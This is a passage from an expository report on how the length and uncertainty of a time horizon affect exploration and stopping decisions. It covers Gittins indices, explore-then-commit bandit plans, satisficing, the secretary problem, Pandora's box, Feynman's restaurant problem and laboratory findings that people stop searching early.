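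According to *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019), as the discount factor approaches 1, the index of an option with normally distributed payoffs gets closer to the quantile of the chooser's belief about its true average that equals the discount factor. A chooser with a factor of 0.99 should value the option at roughly the level that its true average has only a 1% chance of exceeding. This is an optimistic estimate, like an upper confidence bound. The exploration bonus therefore grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the expected number of rounds left, which matches Lattimore's result for a fixed number of rounds.

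The approximation is poor at ordinary discount factors, however. With a factor of 0.99, the quantile lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean of the belief, but the index would be only 1.72 standard deviations above that mean even if one trial revealed the option's true average.

### A horizon that never gets shorter

A chooser with a constant hazard rate has the same expected number of rounds left at every date. With a discount factor of 0.9, they can expect ten rounds at the start and, if they are still playing after fifty rounds, ten more. Because the expected horizon doesn't shrink, the horizon effect is absent.

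Exploration still declines, through learning. Weber's table shows how the bonus falls at a factor of 0.9 for an option with equal numbers of wins and losses, whose expected payoff is always 0.5:

| Wins and losses seen | Index | Exploration bonus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.703 | 0.203 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.635 | 0.135 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.601 | 0.101 |
| 4 and 4 | 0.568 | 0.068 |
| 7 and 7 | 0.545 | 0.045 |

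Each row would be the same in the tenth round or the thousandth. Edwards cites a more general result that more evidence with the same average always lowers the index. *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process* proves that, for normal payoffs, the index never falls as the variance of the belief increases.

Under geometric discounting, an untried option keeps its full exploration bonus over time. If someone has been satisfied with one option for a thousand rounds and it then starts to disappoint, they should be as ready to try an unknown alternative as they were in the first round, whereas with a fixed end date they should be less ready. An observer therefore can't conclude that experimenting late in a long sequence is a mistake without knowing which kind of deadline the person faces.

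### When the deadline itself is uncertain

A known, constant hazard rate is a special case. People usually have to estimate the rate, and the fact that the process has not yet ended is evidence about it.

Suppose some event will end the process, and the chooser thinks its yearly chance is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.05. The expected time left is 1/0.5 = 2 years in the first case and 1/0.05 = 20 years in the second, for an average of 11 years.

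Three years then pass without the event. This had a probability of 0.5³ = 0.125 under the high hazard and 0.95³ = 0.857 under the low one. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the low hazard rises from one half to 0.857/(0.125 + 0.857) = 0.873. The expected time left is now

0.127 × 2 + 0.873 × 20 ≈ 17.7 years

The chooser is three years older but expects to have nearly seven more years left than at the start. The hazard has stayed fixed at either 0.5 or 0.05 all along, but the chooser's estimate of the hazard for the next year has fallen from 27.5% to 10.7%.

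A hazard that rises over time has the opposite effect. If the chance of the event is 1% in the first year and rises by one percentage point each year, as it might with an ageing machine, the expected time left falls, but by less than the time that has passed. After three years without the event, it has fallen by only 2.4 years, because the chooser can now rule out the earliest endings.

| Kind of deadline | Expected years left at the start | After 3 years without the event | After 10 years without the event |
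|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Hazard rising by one point a year | 12.2 | 9.8 | 6.5 |
| Constant hazard of 1 in 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Hazard of 0.5 or 0.05, unknown which | 11 | 17.7 | 20.0 |

In each row, the chooser should be more willing to try an untested option when the horizon is longer. If a single trial would reveal everything, the formula √H/(1 + √H) applies to every row, because the trial's benefit depends only on the expected number of later rounds, not on its distribution. With 11 years expected, trying the option now is better than never trying it if the sure alternative yields less than 0.768 a year. After three years, this threshold has fallen to 0.739 with the fixed date and risen to 0.808 with the unknown hazard. When the chooser learns gradually, the distribution of the end date also matters, because an early end may cut the learning short.

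An unknown hazard also creates a reason to wait. Take a sure alternative that pays 0.79 a year, which is between the two thresholds of 0.768 and 0.808. The expected totals, from the start until the event, are:

- 8.62 for trying the unknown option at once
- 8.69 for never trying it
- 8.73 for taking the sure payoff for three years and then trying the other option
- 8.74 for waiting five years, which is the best plan

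The trial is a good idea from the first day if the hazard is low and a bad one if it is high. The chooser doesn't know the hazard at the start, but a process with a high hazard will probably end within a few years, so if it is still running after five years, the hazard is very likely low.

This is consistent with Berry and Fristedt's theorem that a chooser who has taken the known option once should keep taking it. The theorem requires regular weights, under which the expected number of rounds left never goes up as play continues. The fixed date, the constant hazard and the rising hazard all meet this condition, but the unknown hazard does not. When the expected number of rounds left can go up, it can be right to put off exploration. The same point matters for forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, which are also estimates of a hazard.

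### Other discount patterns

In the proof by fair charges, the constant discount factor ensures that an option's charges are the same whenever the gambler plays it. Delaying an option by one round multiplies both its discounted future payoffs and the discounted number of rounds spent on it by γ, which cancels out of their ratio. If the chance of continuing depends on the date, the effect of a delay doesn't cancel, so an option's charges depend on when the gambler plays it. Changing the order of play then changes the lists of charges that the gambler is supposed to merge.

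The index rule can fail before a fixed deadline even when all payoffs are known. Consider a project that yields nothing for two rounds and 12 in the third, and a small job that yields 5 in one round, with neither yielding anything afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, the project's index is 0.81 × 12/(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 3.59 and the job's is 5. Doing the job first is correct, with a discounted total of 13.75 against 13.37 for starting with the project. If there is instead no discounting and a fixed end after three rounds, the indices are 4 and 5, so the rule still puts the job first. That leaves too few rounds to finish the project, and the total is 5 instead of the 12 from doing the project first. Each round of delay reduces the project's value by a fixed proportion under constant discounting, but can eliminate it entirely when there is a deadline.

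The Gittins index theorem fails when the hazard is unknown for the same reason it fails with a deadline. Each round that passes changes the estimated time left, and therefore the index of every option.

Without the theorem, one can solve small problems by backward induction, including the date or the belief about the hazard in the state. For larger problems, one can recalculate an index every round from the current outlook, as the finite-horizon rule does. *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process* also points to simple index rules by Tze Leung Lai and Fu Chang that are asymptotically optimal both as a fixed number of rounds grows and as a discount factor approaches 1. The choice between these two ways of weighting the future therefore matters less to the rules' performance as the horizon lengthens, but this doesn't help a chooser with few rounds left.

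Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, call the optimality theorem fragile because small changes to the problem often break the proof completely. But they think the idea behind the index survives, and they recommend it as a design principle. Each uncertain option is valued by the sure payoff that would be equally good, and the option with the highest value is chosen.

The theorem holds without discounting if each option eventually ends on its own, as in the Pandora's box problem, where the chooser pays to open boxes and keeps one prize. It can also hold when new options arrive. If jobs join a queue at random but at a steady average rate, serving the job with the highest index gives the shortest average wait. This is no longer guaranteed if jobs can arrive in any pattern. A steady arrival rate resembles a constant hazard because, in both cases, the future looks the same at every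 date.

Where the theorem doesn't apply, the case for the index rests on how well it performs. One of Scully and Terenin's examples is Bayesian optimisation, the search for the best setting of an expensive system by testing a few settings at a time. Neighbouring settings tend to give similar results, so the options aren't independent, as the theorem requires, yet rules based on the index do well in experiments. Another example is scheduling work to avoid very long delays instead of reducing the average delay. These successes don't establish that the approach will do well on other problems, and Scully and Terenin describe working out where it does as an active area of research.

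In the example with the unknown hazard, suppose the sure alternative is 0.79 and the chooser recalculates the index every year. The index is 0.768 at the start, 0.788 after one year and 0.800 after two, so the chooser tries the unknown option after two years. The expected total is 8.71, which is better than trying at once or never trying, and only 0.02 below the best plan. The chooser tries it three years too early because the index compares trying now with never trying, and so leaves out what another year of waiting would reveal about the hazard.

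## How much to explore and what share of the time to spend on it

A chooser can use an index to decide which option to take next, but can't easily work out from it how much testing to expect over the whole sequence. People who plan ahead often want that number. A company with two versions of a website may show both to its visitors for a while and then use the better one for the rest of the month. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, call this the most natural approach and calculate how much reward it gives up.

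### Regret and the explore-then-commit plan

Regret is the expected payoff that a chooser loses by not knowing the best option from the start:

regret = (number of rounds) × (average payoff of the best option) − (expected total payoff of the options chosen)

In an explore-then-commit plan, the chooser tries each option m times and then takes whichever did better in all the remaining rounds. Suppose there are two options and n rounds, the payoffs follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and the options' true averages differ by d, the gap. Regret then has two parts:

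- During the test, the worse option takes up m rounds, which costs md.
- If the worse option happens to do better in the test, the chooser loses d in each of the other n − 2m rounds.

The difference between the two test averages is normally distributed around d with variance 2/m. The test misleads the chooser when this difference has the wrong sign, which requires a result at least d√(m/2) standard deviations from its expected value. A standard limit on the tail of the bell curve puts the chance of this at no more than exp(−md²/4). Replacing n − 2m with n for simplicity gives

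regret ≤ md + nd × exp(−md²/4)

One more trial of each option adds d to the first term and shrinks the second by a proportion of about d²/4. The right-hand side is lowest where these two effects balance, at

m = (4/d²) × ln(nd²/4)

rounded up to a whole number, with a minimum of one trial. The University of Mannheim sets this derivation as an exercise for its students.

The horizon appears only inside the logarithm, so it has a weak effect on m. With a gap of 0.5, the formula becomes 16 × ln(n/16), which gives 30 trials of each option for 100 rounds, 67 for 1,000 and 104 for 10,000.

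### Fewer trials, but a larger share of the rounds

The trials take up 60% of the time with 100 rounds, 13% with 1,000 and 2% with 10,000. A shorter horizon therefore lowers the amount of exploration but can raise its share. A chooser who spends most of a short project testing hasn't necessarily ignored the deadline.

These numbers minimise an upper bound on regret, however, and not regret itself. The bound greatly overstates the chance of a mistake when m is small. After 12 trials of each option with a gap of 0.5, it allows a 47% chance of choosing wrongly, while the true chance is 11%. Garivier and colleagues also give the exact formula:

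regret = d × [m + (n − 2m) × (chance that the worse option wins the test)]

Calculating this for each m shows that the best plan needs far fewer trials.

| Rounds | Trials of each option that minimise the bound | Share of rounds | Trials of each option that minimise regret | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 40% | 3 | 30% |
| 50 | 19 | 76% | 7 | 28% |
| 100 | 30 | 60% | 12 | 24% |
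| 1,000 | 67 | 13% | 38 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 104 | 2% | 71 | 1.4% |

With 100 rounds, the expected regret is 10.2 if the chooser tries each option 12 times, 15.5 if they try each 30 times, and 25 if they pick one at random and stay with it. Under the best plan, the chance of committing to the worse option rises as the time available shrinks, from 0.14% with 10,000 rounds to 1.5% with 1,000 and 11% with 100.

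According to the bound, the share of time spent exploring peaks at about 74% when the horizon n is near 43, then falls quickly as n shrinks further. Below 16 rounds, the formula gives a negative number of trials, so the minimum of one trial applies.

In the exact calculation, the best share of rounds to spend testing is still about one third at short horizons, apart from the effects of rounding. A chooser who has no idea which option is better loses nothing by testing both equally, because a guess would be wrong half the time anyway. Testing each option m times helps only in the remaining n − 2m rounds, and the benefit per round grows roughly with the square root of m as long as the evidence is weak. The product (n − 2m) × √m is largest when m is n/6, which means testing takes n/3 rounds in total.

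As the horizon shrinks, the best share of time to spend exploring falls to zero if one option looks worse than the other before any testing. In this report's first example, the best plan tries the untested option once, which takes 10% of the time with ten rounds left and 33% with three. With two rounds left, the best plan doesn't try it at all.

The best share depends on the horizon, the gap between the options and what the chooser already believes. With 1,000 rounds, narrowing the gap from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the best number of trials of each option from 38 to about 140, or 28% of the rounds in total. Bandit problems have no general counterpart to the 37% rule of the secretary problem, in which someone looking for the single best candidate rejects the first 37% before considering any.

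### Letting the results decide when to stop testing

A company seldom knows the gap before it runs a test, since it tests largely to find the gap. So it has no good way to fix m beforehand, but it can keep testing both options until the results are clear enough.

Garivier and colleagues study a rule of this kind. After m trials of each option, the chooser commits if the two averages differ by more than

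√(4 × ln(n/2m) / m)

The chooser needs stronger evidence to stop testing when the horizon n is longer. After 20 trials of each option, a difference of 0.43 is enough if n is 100 rounds, but the chooser needs 0.80 if n is 1,000 and 1.05 if n is 10,000. The required difference also shrinks as testing uses up the available rounds, and reaches zero when none are left.

For long horizons, the best plan of each type has regret of about C × ln(n)/d, where the constant C depends on what the chooser knows and is allowed to do.

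| Type of plan | C if the chooser knows the gap | C if the chooser doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of trials, then commit | 4 | no workable number |
| Test until the results are clear, then commit | 1 | 4 |
| Never commit for good | 1/2 | 2 |

The drop from 4 to 1 comes from a result Abraham Wald published in 1945. A test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough needs, on average, about a quarter as many observations as a fixed-length test with the same small risk of error. The evidence is often clear early, and a plan with a fixed m wastes the trials that follow.

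The last row is better again because the chooser can still change their mind, whereas someone who has committed is stuck with an option that looked good in the test and then disappoints. The factor of two when the gap is unknown also has a statistical reason. In an equal test, both averages are uncertain. Under a rule such as UCB, the chooser takes the leading option in most rounds and so learns its average almost exactly, leaving only the other average uncertain. This halves the variance of the difference between them, so the chooser needs about half as many trials of the worse option.

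These limits hold only if the chooser tests both options equally before committing, a condition that *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) repeats. Without it, a plan that uses an index rule throughout and never leaves its testing phase would count as explore-then-commit, so the two kinds of plan would no longer be distinct.

The constants describe what happens as the number of rounds, n, grows without limit, so they are a poor guide for short horizons. Garivier and colleagues simulated five strategies 400,000 times with a gap, d, of 0.2. On short horizons, testing until the results were clear and then committing did very well, even though the chooser didn't know the gap. The other strategies, including those given the gap, began to beat it only when nd² was much larger than 10, which here means well over 250 rounds. With few rounds left, a chooser has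 less to gain from being able to reconsider.

### Logarithm, square root and two-thirds power

Three growth rates appear repeatedly in bandit theory, and they differ because they rest on different assumptions about the gap.

When the gap d stays the same as the horizon n lengthens, regret and the number of test trials grow with the logarithm of n. A mistake can lose up to nd in reward, so the chooser has to reduce its probability to roughly 1/n, which takes a number of trials proportional to ln(n)/d². The chooser must either know the gap or use the results to determine how long to test.

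If the gap may be any size, worst-case regret grows in proportion to the **square root of n**. A large gap shows up quickly in the data. A very small one is hard to detect, but choosing the wrong option then adds little regret. The gap that causes the most regret lies in between, and it shrinks as the horizon lengthens. In the exact formula above, it is about 6/√n. Regret is then about 1.03 × √n under the best fixed plan, even though that plan uses knowledge of the gap.

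**n to the power of two-thirds.** Regret grows at this rate when the chooser has to fix m in advance without knowing the gap. The most harmful gap for a given m is √(2/m). If gaps are no larger than 1, the bound on regret becomes

m + 0.86 × n/√m

which is lowest when m is about 0.57 × n^(2/3). This gives 12 trials of each option for 100 rounds, 57 for 1,000 and 264 for 10,000. Lecture notes from the University of Washington prove a bound with the same growth rate, apart from a logarithm, for any number of options.

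When exploration grows with the logarithm or the two-thirds power of the horizon, its share of the time falls as the horizon lengthens. The fall is slower under the two-thirds power, from 24% to 11% to 5% in the three cases above. If the gap is instead the one that causes the most regret for each horizon, the share stays at about a fifth at every horizon length. With 10,000 rounds, the chooser then tests each option about 1,000 times, compared with 71 times for a gap of 0.5.

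In all three cases, a shorter horizon means fewer trials. If the difference between the two options stays the same, those trials should still take up a larger share of the time, unless one option already looks worse. Someone comparing separate projects of different lengths has no reason to expect a larger share in the shorter ones, because the differences between the options may vary too.

### Looking for a good-enough option

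So far, the chooser's goal has been to find the better of two options, and the horizon has only affected how much to explore. When there are many options, a short horizon should also change the goal.

*Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) starts with a simple case in which there are K options, each with a fixed payoff drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. One trial reveals an option's payoff exactly. The chance of having found the best option after t trials is at most t/K, so with a million options, a thousand trials give at most a 0.1% chance.

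Finding an option close to the best is much easier. If the chooser accepts the first one with a payoff of at least 1 − ε, the search takes about 1/ε trials on average, however many options there are, or ten trials when ε = 0.1. The economist Herbert Simon called settling on a satisfactory option in this way "satisficing."

Some popular rules do badly here because they are designed to find the best option. One is Thompson sampling, which grew out of Thompson's 1933 paper. In each round, the chooser draws a possible payoff for every option at random from their current beliefs and takes the option with the highest draw. With an endless supply of options, some untried option always has a higher draw than any already tried. The chooser therefore never takes the same option twice and earns 0.5 a round on average, the same as choosing at random.

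Russo, Tse and Van Roy (2017), in *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling*, calculated how much satisficing helps when the horizon is limited and uncertain, as it is for a recommendation system that can't predict how many more times it will interact with a user. They model this with a constant discount factor γ, so the expected number of rounds left is H = 1/(1 − γ). Accepting any option within 1/√H of the best has an expected regret of at most √H, compared with H/2 for Thompson sampling.

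A rough calculation shows where the square root comes from. The search takes about 1/ε rounds and loses about 1/2 in each. After that, the accepted option falls short of the best by ε/2 on average for about H rounds:

regret ≈ 1/(2ε) + Hε/2

This is lowest at ε = 1/√H, where it equals √H.

| Expected rounds left | Lowest acceptable payoff | Options tried, on average | Tries as a share of rounds | Regret, at most | Regret when seeking the best |
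|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.68 | 3.2 | 32% | 3.2 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 10 | 10% | 10 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 100 | 1% | 100 | 5,000 |

The number of options worth trying grows with the square root of the expected horizon, so a longer horizon justifies more exploration in total but a smaller share of the time spent on it. A longer horizon also raises the standard for accepting an option. Someone who expects ten rounds should accept an option that someone who expects 10,000 should reject.

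Under the Gittins index formula from the previous section, √H/(1 + √H), the optimal chooser keeps the first option that pays at least 0.760 when 10 rounds are expected, 0.909 when 100 are expected and 0.990 when 10,000 are expected. The simpler rule is slightly too lenient at short horizons and almost exact at long ones.

Russo and Van Roy extend the reasoning beyond this example with a general bound. The chooser first picks a target, which may be the best option or something easier to find. Regret is then at most

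s × H + √(Γ × I / (1 − γ²))

where:

- s is how far the target falls short of the best option, on average, in each round
- I is the amount of information needed to identify the target
- Γ measures how much regret the chooser incurs for each unit of information

The first term grows in proportion to H, but the second grows only with the square root of H if Γ stays the same. A long horizon therefore favours a demanding target with a small s, even if identifying it takes a lot of information. With a short horizon, an easier target gives a smaller bound. In the example with uniform payoffs, identifying the best of a million options takes about 20 bits of information, while identifying the first option within 0.1 of the best takes 4.7 bits, however many options there are.

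When payoffs are noisy, the difficulty depends mainly on how common good-enough options are. If a fraction δ of the options are good enough, regret relative to that standard grows at most like √(H/δ) over a horizon of H rounds, apart from logarithms. Russo and Van Roy also constructed cases in which no method can do much better. The bound is loose for easier problems. With uniform payoffs, it implies that regret grows with the two-thirds power of the horizon, but their simulations, with horizons from about 150 to 36,000 rounds, suggest the square root. They attribute the difference to most options in the uniform case being easy to tell apart from the good-enough ones, but left a proof as an open question.

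Their other simulations show the benefit of satisficing when time is limited. With 250 options and a tolerance of 0.05, a satisficing version of Thompson sampling reduced its losses much faster than the original early in a 500-round game, with or without noise. A second experiment had 400 advertisements, some of which shared features, and only 50 rounds. Satisficing earned an average of 1.21 per round, compared with 0.67 for ordinary Thompson sampling. A satisficing rule that ignored the shared features earned 0.79, so much of the gain came from using what one advertisement revealed about others.

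Choosing the right tolerance requires knowing roughly how long the horizon is. If a chooser sets a tolerance of 0.1 because they expect 100 rounds, but the expected number is actually 10,000, their regret is about 500 instead of the 100 they would have with the right tolerance. They accept an option after about ten tries and lose a little in each of the thousands of remaining rounds, when a longer search would have reduced their total loss.

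## Stopping rules: the secretary problem and falling standards

In a stopping problem, the payoff comes from one final choice, whereas someone who settles for a good-enough restaurant keeps eating there. The horizon is the number of candidates still to come. When it is shorter, the chooser may spend less time looking before they will accept anyone, or may accept a candidate they would have turned down earlier.

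The best-known model of this kind is the secretary problem. An employer wants to hire one secretary, under these conditions:

- She knows the number of applicants, n.
- The applicants arrive one at a time, and every order is equally likely.
- She can rank the applicants she has interviewed from best to worst, but learns nothing else about their quality.
- She must accept or reject each applicant straight after the interview, and can't call back anyone she has rejected.
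- She succeeds only if she hires the best of all n applicants. The second best counts for as little as the worst.

Merrill Flood apparently introduced the secretary problem in a 1949 lecture, calling it the "fiancée problem". It first appeared in print in 1960, in Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American*.

### Where the 37% comes from

An applicant who is worse than someone already rejected can't be the best of all, so the employer should hire only a new best, someone better than everyone she has interviewed before. A new best in position r is the best of all n applicants with probability r/n, which increases with r.

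Suppose that applicant r is a new best, but the employer rejects them and plans to hire the next new best instead. She succeeds if some later applicant, in position i, meets two conditions:

- Applicant i is the best of all, which has probability 1/n.
- The best of the i − 1 applicants before them was among the first r, so that she hired nobody in between. This has probability r/(i − 1).

Multiplying these and adding up over all later positions gives

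chance of success after rejecting = (r/n) × [1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/(n − 1)]

If applicant r is the best so far, hiring them succeeds with probability r/n, so the employer should do so if the sum in brackets is 1 or less. The sum has one term for each applicant still to come, so it shrinks with every interview. Once it is right to accept a new best, it stays right until the end.

With ten applicants, the sum at the third interview is 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/9 = 1.33, so the employer should reject even the best applicant so far. At the fourth interview the sum is 0.996, so she should accept an applicant who is the best so far. She therefore passes over the first three applicants and hires the first one after them who is better than all three.

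For large n, the sum is close to ln(n/r), which equals 1 when r is n/e, or about 37% of n. Her chance of success is then also about 1/e, whether there are a hundred applicants or a hundred million.

| Applicants | Pass over | Share of applicants | Chance of hiring the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 1 | 25% | 45.8% |
| 5 | 2 | 40% | 43.3% |
| 10 | 3 | 30% | 39.9% |
| 100 | 37 | 37% | 37.1% |

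Apart from rounding, the looking phase shrinks in proportion to the number of applicants. In the explore-then-commit plans, the share of time spent exploring usually rose as the horizon shrank, because the gap between the options took about as long to detect. The secretary problem has no fixed gap to detect. The employer sees only ranks, so the best of the first 37 applicants out of 100 is as informative a benchmark as the best of the first 370 out of 1,000.

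A shorter horizon changes the best strategy even in the middle of a search. Suppose the employer expects 100 applicants, has interviewed 25, and then hears that only 40 will come. She knows as much about the first 25 as before, but the looking phase for 40 applicants is 15, so she should now hire the next applicant who is better than everyone before. This gives her a 30% chance of hiring the best of the 40. If she sticks to her original plan and passes over the first 37, her chance is 7%.

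### An unknown number of applicants

Someone looking for a flat seldom knows how many will come on the market. Mathematicians first handled this by assuming the chooser has a probability distribution over the number of options. This generally makes the best plan much harder to find, and for some distributions even that plan has almost no chance of success.

In 1984, F. Thomas Bruss found a rule that doesn't use the number of applicants. In his model, the chooser knows when the search begins and ends, and each applicant's arrival time is drawn independently from the same known distribution over that period. The chooser looks without choosing until the time by which 37% (again 1/e) of arrivals are expected to have occurred, then takes the first applicant better than all the earlier ones. If flats are equally likely to appear at any point in a ten-month search, this means looking for 3.7 months,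 or less if most of them appear in the early months.

This rule finds the best option with a probability of at least 1/e, however many there are. To see why, measure time by the share of arrivals that should have occurred so far, so that it runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the best option arrives at time t, after the looking phase. There are two possibilities:

- If nothing arrived earlier, the chooser takes the best option for certain.
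- If something did, the best of those earlier arrivals is equally likely to have come at any time before t. With probability (1/e)/t it came during the looking phase, in which case the chooser is still searching when the best option arrives.

The chance of success given t is therefore at least (1/e)/t. Integrating this from t = 1/e to t = 1 gives (1/e) × ln(e), which is 1/e.

But the chooser ends up with nothing if the best option arrives during the looking phase, which also happens with probability 1/e. The rule still requires a known end date, because the chooser has to know when 37% of the search time has passed.

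### When quality counts, not just being the best

Few employers would consider the second-best of 100 applicants worthless. *A new secretary problem with rank-based selection and cardinal payoffs* (Bearden, 2006) changes only the payoff. Each applicant's quality is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and the employer's payoff is the quality of whoever she hires. She still learns only whether each applicant is the best so far, and she must take the last one if she reaches them.

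If she starts accepting at position c, her expected payoff is (2cn − c² + c − n)/(2cn). This is highest when c is √n or a whole number next to it, so she should pass over about the first √n − 1 applicants.

| Applicants | Pass over if only the best counts | Pass over if quality counts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 25 | 9 | 4 |
| 100 | 37 | 9 |
| 10,000 | about 3,680 | 99 |

Bearden remarked that he had no "dinner table explanation" for the square root, but rearranging his formula goes some way towards one:

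expected payoff = 1 + 1/(2n) − c/(2n) − 1/(2c)

The two subtracted terms are the losses in expected quality from looking for too long and for too short a time. The longer the employer looks, the more likely she is to let the best applicant go. If she does, she has to take the last one, whose average quality is only 0.5. This lowers expected quality by about c/(2n). If she looks for less time, the person she hires has beaten fewer rivals, which lowers expected quality by about 1/(2c). The two losses are equal when c = √n.

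With 100 applicants, passing over the first nine yields an average quality of 0.905, while the 37% rule yields 0.802. The 37% rule finds the very best applicant 37% of the time, compared with 22%, but it also leaves the employer with the last applicant 37% of the time, compared with 9%. Popular advice to spend 37% of a search just looking, whether for a spouse or for a career in AI safety, therefore assumes that only the very best option has any value, which few searchers would accept.

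With fewer applicants, the looking phase gets shorter but takes up a larger share of the search. Cutting the number of applicants from 10,000 to 100 shortens the looking phase from 99 applicants to nine, which raises its share from 1% to 9%. Its length grows roughly with the square root of the number of applicants, and satisficing with many options gave the same pattern.

### Offers of known quality

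The employer had to interview people to find out what a good applicant looks like. In a version that Leo Moser solved in 1956, the chooser already knows this. For example, a house seller receives offers one at a time and knows that each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. She sees the exact amount, must accept or reject it at once, and gets the amount she accepts.

The seller should accept an offer if it is higher than what she can expect from continuing. If only one more offer is to come, she would have to take it, and it is worth 0.5 on average, so she should accept anything above 0.5 now.

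Write v for the value of continuing when a certain number of offers remain. With one more offer to come, she will accept that extra offer if it is above v, which happens with probability 1 − v, and it is then worth (1 + v)/2 on average. Otherwise she continues, which is worth v. The value of continuing is therefore

(1 − v) × (1 + v)/2 + v × v = (1 + v²)/2

Starting from 0.5, this gives:

| Offers still to come | Lowest offer to accept now |
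|---|---|
| 5 | 0.775 |
| 4 | 0.742 |
| 3 | 0.695 |
| 2 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0.500 |

The seller's standard falls with each rejection, and faster towards the end. It drops by 0.033 when the number of offers left goes from five to four, and by 0.125 when it goes from two to one. *When to stop*, which reports a laboratory experiment on this kind of search, notes that the optimal thresholds fall steadily whatever the number of candidates.

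This decline occurs because the seller has fewer chances left of a high offer, which makes continuing less attractive. Learning can't explain it, because she knew the distribution of offers from the start and learns nothing about the next offer from the current one. The cause also differs from the one in a bandit problem, where exploring yields findings to use later.

### Going back to an earlier offer

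The seller's standard falls only because she loses every offer she rejects. If she could return to earlier offers (recall) and looking were free, she would wait for all the offers and take the highest. With recall, she has to decide when to stop only if each look costs something.

The economist Martin Weitzman modeled such a search as the Pandora's box problem. Each closed box contains one prize. The chooser knows what each box costs to open and how likely each possible prize is, but must open the box to see which prize it holds. They may open any number of boxes, in any order, and keep one of the prizes they find.

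Scully and Terenin work through a case in which the chooser already has a prize of 10 and two boxes are still closed, each costing 1 to open. Box A holds 14 or nothing, with equal probability. Box B holds 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing.

A box's index is the prize in hand at which opening the box would be just worth its cost:

- Box A: ½ × (14 − 12) = 1, so its index is 12.
- Box B: 1/5 × (18 − 13) = 1, so its index is 13.

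Weitzman showed that the chooser should open the box with the highest index and stop once the best prize in hand exceeds every remaining index. Here that means opening B first, then A if B is empty, for an expected total of 11.4 after costs, compared with 11.3 for opening A first. If the chooser could open only one box, A would be the better choice, worth 11 against 10.6 for B. With both boxes available, it is better to try B, the long shot, while A remains as a second chance.

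Each index depends only on its own box, so the indices of 12 and 13 would be the same however many other boxes there were. If the chooser's current prize makes none of the boxes worth opening, they should stop, because opening more boxes can only improve that prize, and the remaining boxes would still not be worth opening. If some box is worth opening on its own, they should continue. The number of boxes left affects neither conclusion.

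If the house seller pays 0.02 for each further offer and can go back to earlier ones (recall), her threshold is 0.80 at every stage. This is the x at which the expected improvement from one more offer, (1 − x)²/2, equals 0.02.

| Offers still to come | No recall, free offers | No recall, 0.02 per offer | Recall, 0.02 per offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.861 | 0.778 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.775 | 0.722 | 0.80 |
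| 3 | 0.695 | 0.657 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.595 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.480 | 0.80 |

As the number of offers grows, the threshold for costly offers without recall approaches the same 0.80. Someone with an endless supply of offers has no use for the ones she has rejected, so recall makes no difference. As the supply runs out, recall becomes valuable and keeps her standard from falling.

Even with recall, a deadline can change which box to open. Scully and Terenin point out that if the chooser in their example could open only one more box, it should be A, the safer one. With two openings left, the chooser should open the long shot first. The level at which the chooser should stop is still 13.

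### A favourite restaurant

Standards can fall even with recall if the chooser benefits from a discovery repeatedly. At lunch in a Thai restaurant in the late 1970s, Ralph Leighton couldn't decide between his favourite dish and something new. His friend, the physicist Richard Feynman, turned the choice into a mathematical problem, but left only handwritten notes that nobody could follow for decades. Christian, Russek and Griffiths (2026) deciphered the notes and proved that his solution is optimal in *Resolving Feynman's restaurant problem reveals optimal solutions and human strategies*.

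In their version, a visitor spends a fixed number of nights in a city. Each restaurant has a fixed quality between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and one visit reveals it. The visitor can return to any restaurant and wants the highest total over all the nights. With n nights left, including tonight, they should try new places until they find one better than

√n / (√n + 1)

This threshold is 0.76 with ten nights left, 0.69 with five and 0.5 on the last night. The same formula applied earlier to a chooser with a constant chance of continuing, with the expected number of rounds in place of n.

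The derivation is also the same, balancing the loss from trying somewhere new tonight against the gains on later nights. The seller who can go back to earlier offers makes almost the same comparison, but she collects the improvement once, while the visitor collects it on every remaining night.

The best threshold also stays constant in two other versions of the problem that psychologists have tested. In one, which Bhatia and colleagues studied, people could search for as long as they liked at a fixed cost per option. In the other, from Wilson and colleagues, the game had the same chance of ending after every decision. As Christian and colleagues explain, the reason is the same as under a constant hazard rate.

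### What people do in the laboratory

Experiments on the secretary problem have mostly found that people stop too soon. Seale and Rapoport (1997) gave people the classical version, in which they see only ranks and succeed only by choosing the best applicant. Participants tended to stop earlier than the optimal rule prescribes, and didn't improve with repetition.

Bearden suspected that the all-or-nothing payoff might explain why people stop early, since people who care about quality should stop earlier than the 37% rule says. Bearden, Rapoport and Murphy (2006), in *Sequential Observation and Selection with Rank-Dependent Payoffs*, tested a version in which the payoff rises with the applicant's quality. In two experiments, people still stopped earlier than the best policy for that payoff, so the all-or-nothing payoff can't be the whole explanation.

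Economists found a similar pattern in laboratory job searches. Cox and Oaxaca (1989) used a search with a fixed number of periods, and other economists used different versions. Participants searched less than would maximize their average earnings. Risk aversion could explain some of this, because an offer in hand is certain and the next one isn't. But Kogut (1990) and Sonnemans (1998) both found too little search even after accounting for risk aversion. People may also find searching tiresome, which the experimenter's calculation leaves out.

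Stopping somewhat early only slightly lowers the chance of hiring the best applicant. With 100 applicants, an employer who passes over the first 25 instead of the first 37 lowers her chance from 37.1% to 35.0%. From the results of a few dozen rounds, she could hardly tell which rule was better. Early stopping is therefore weak evidence that people misunderstand the problem, and it isn't surprising that they keep doing it.

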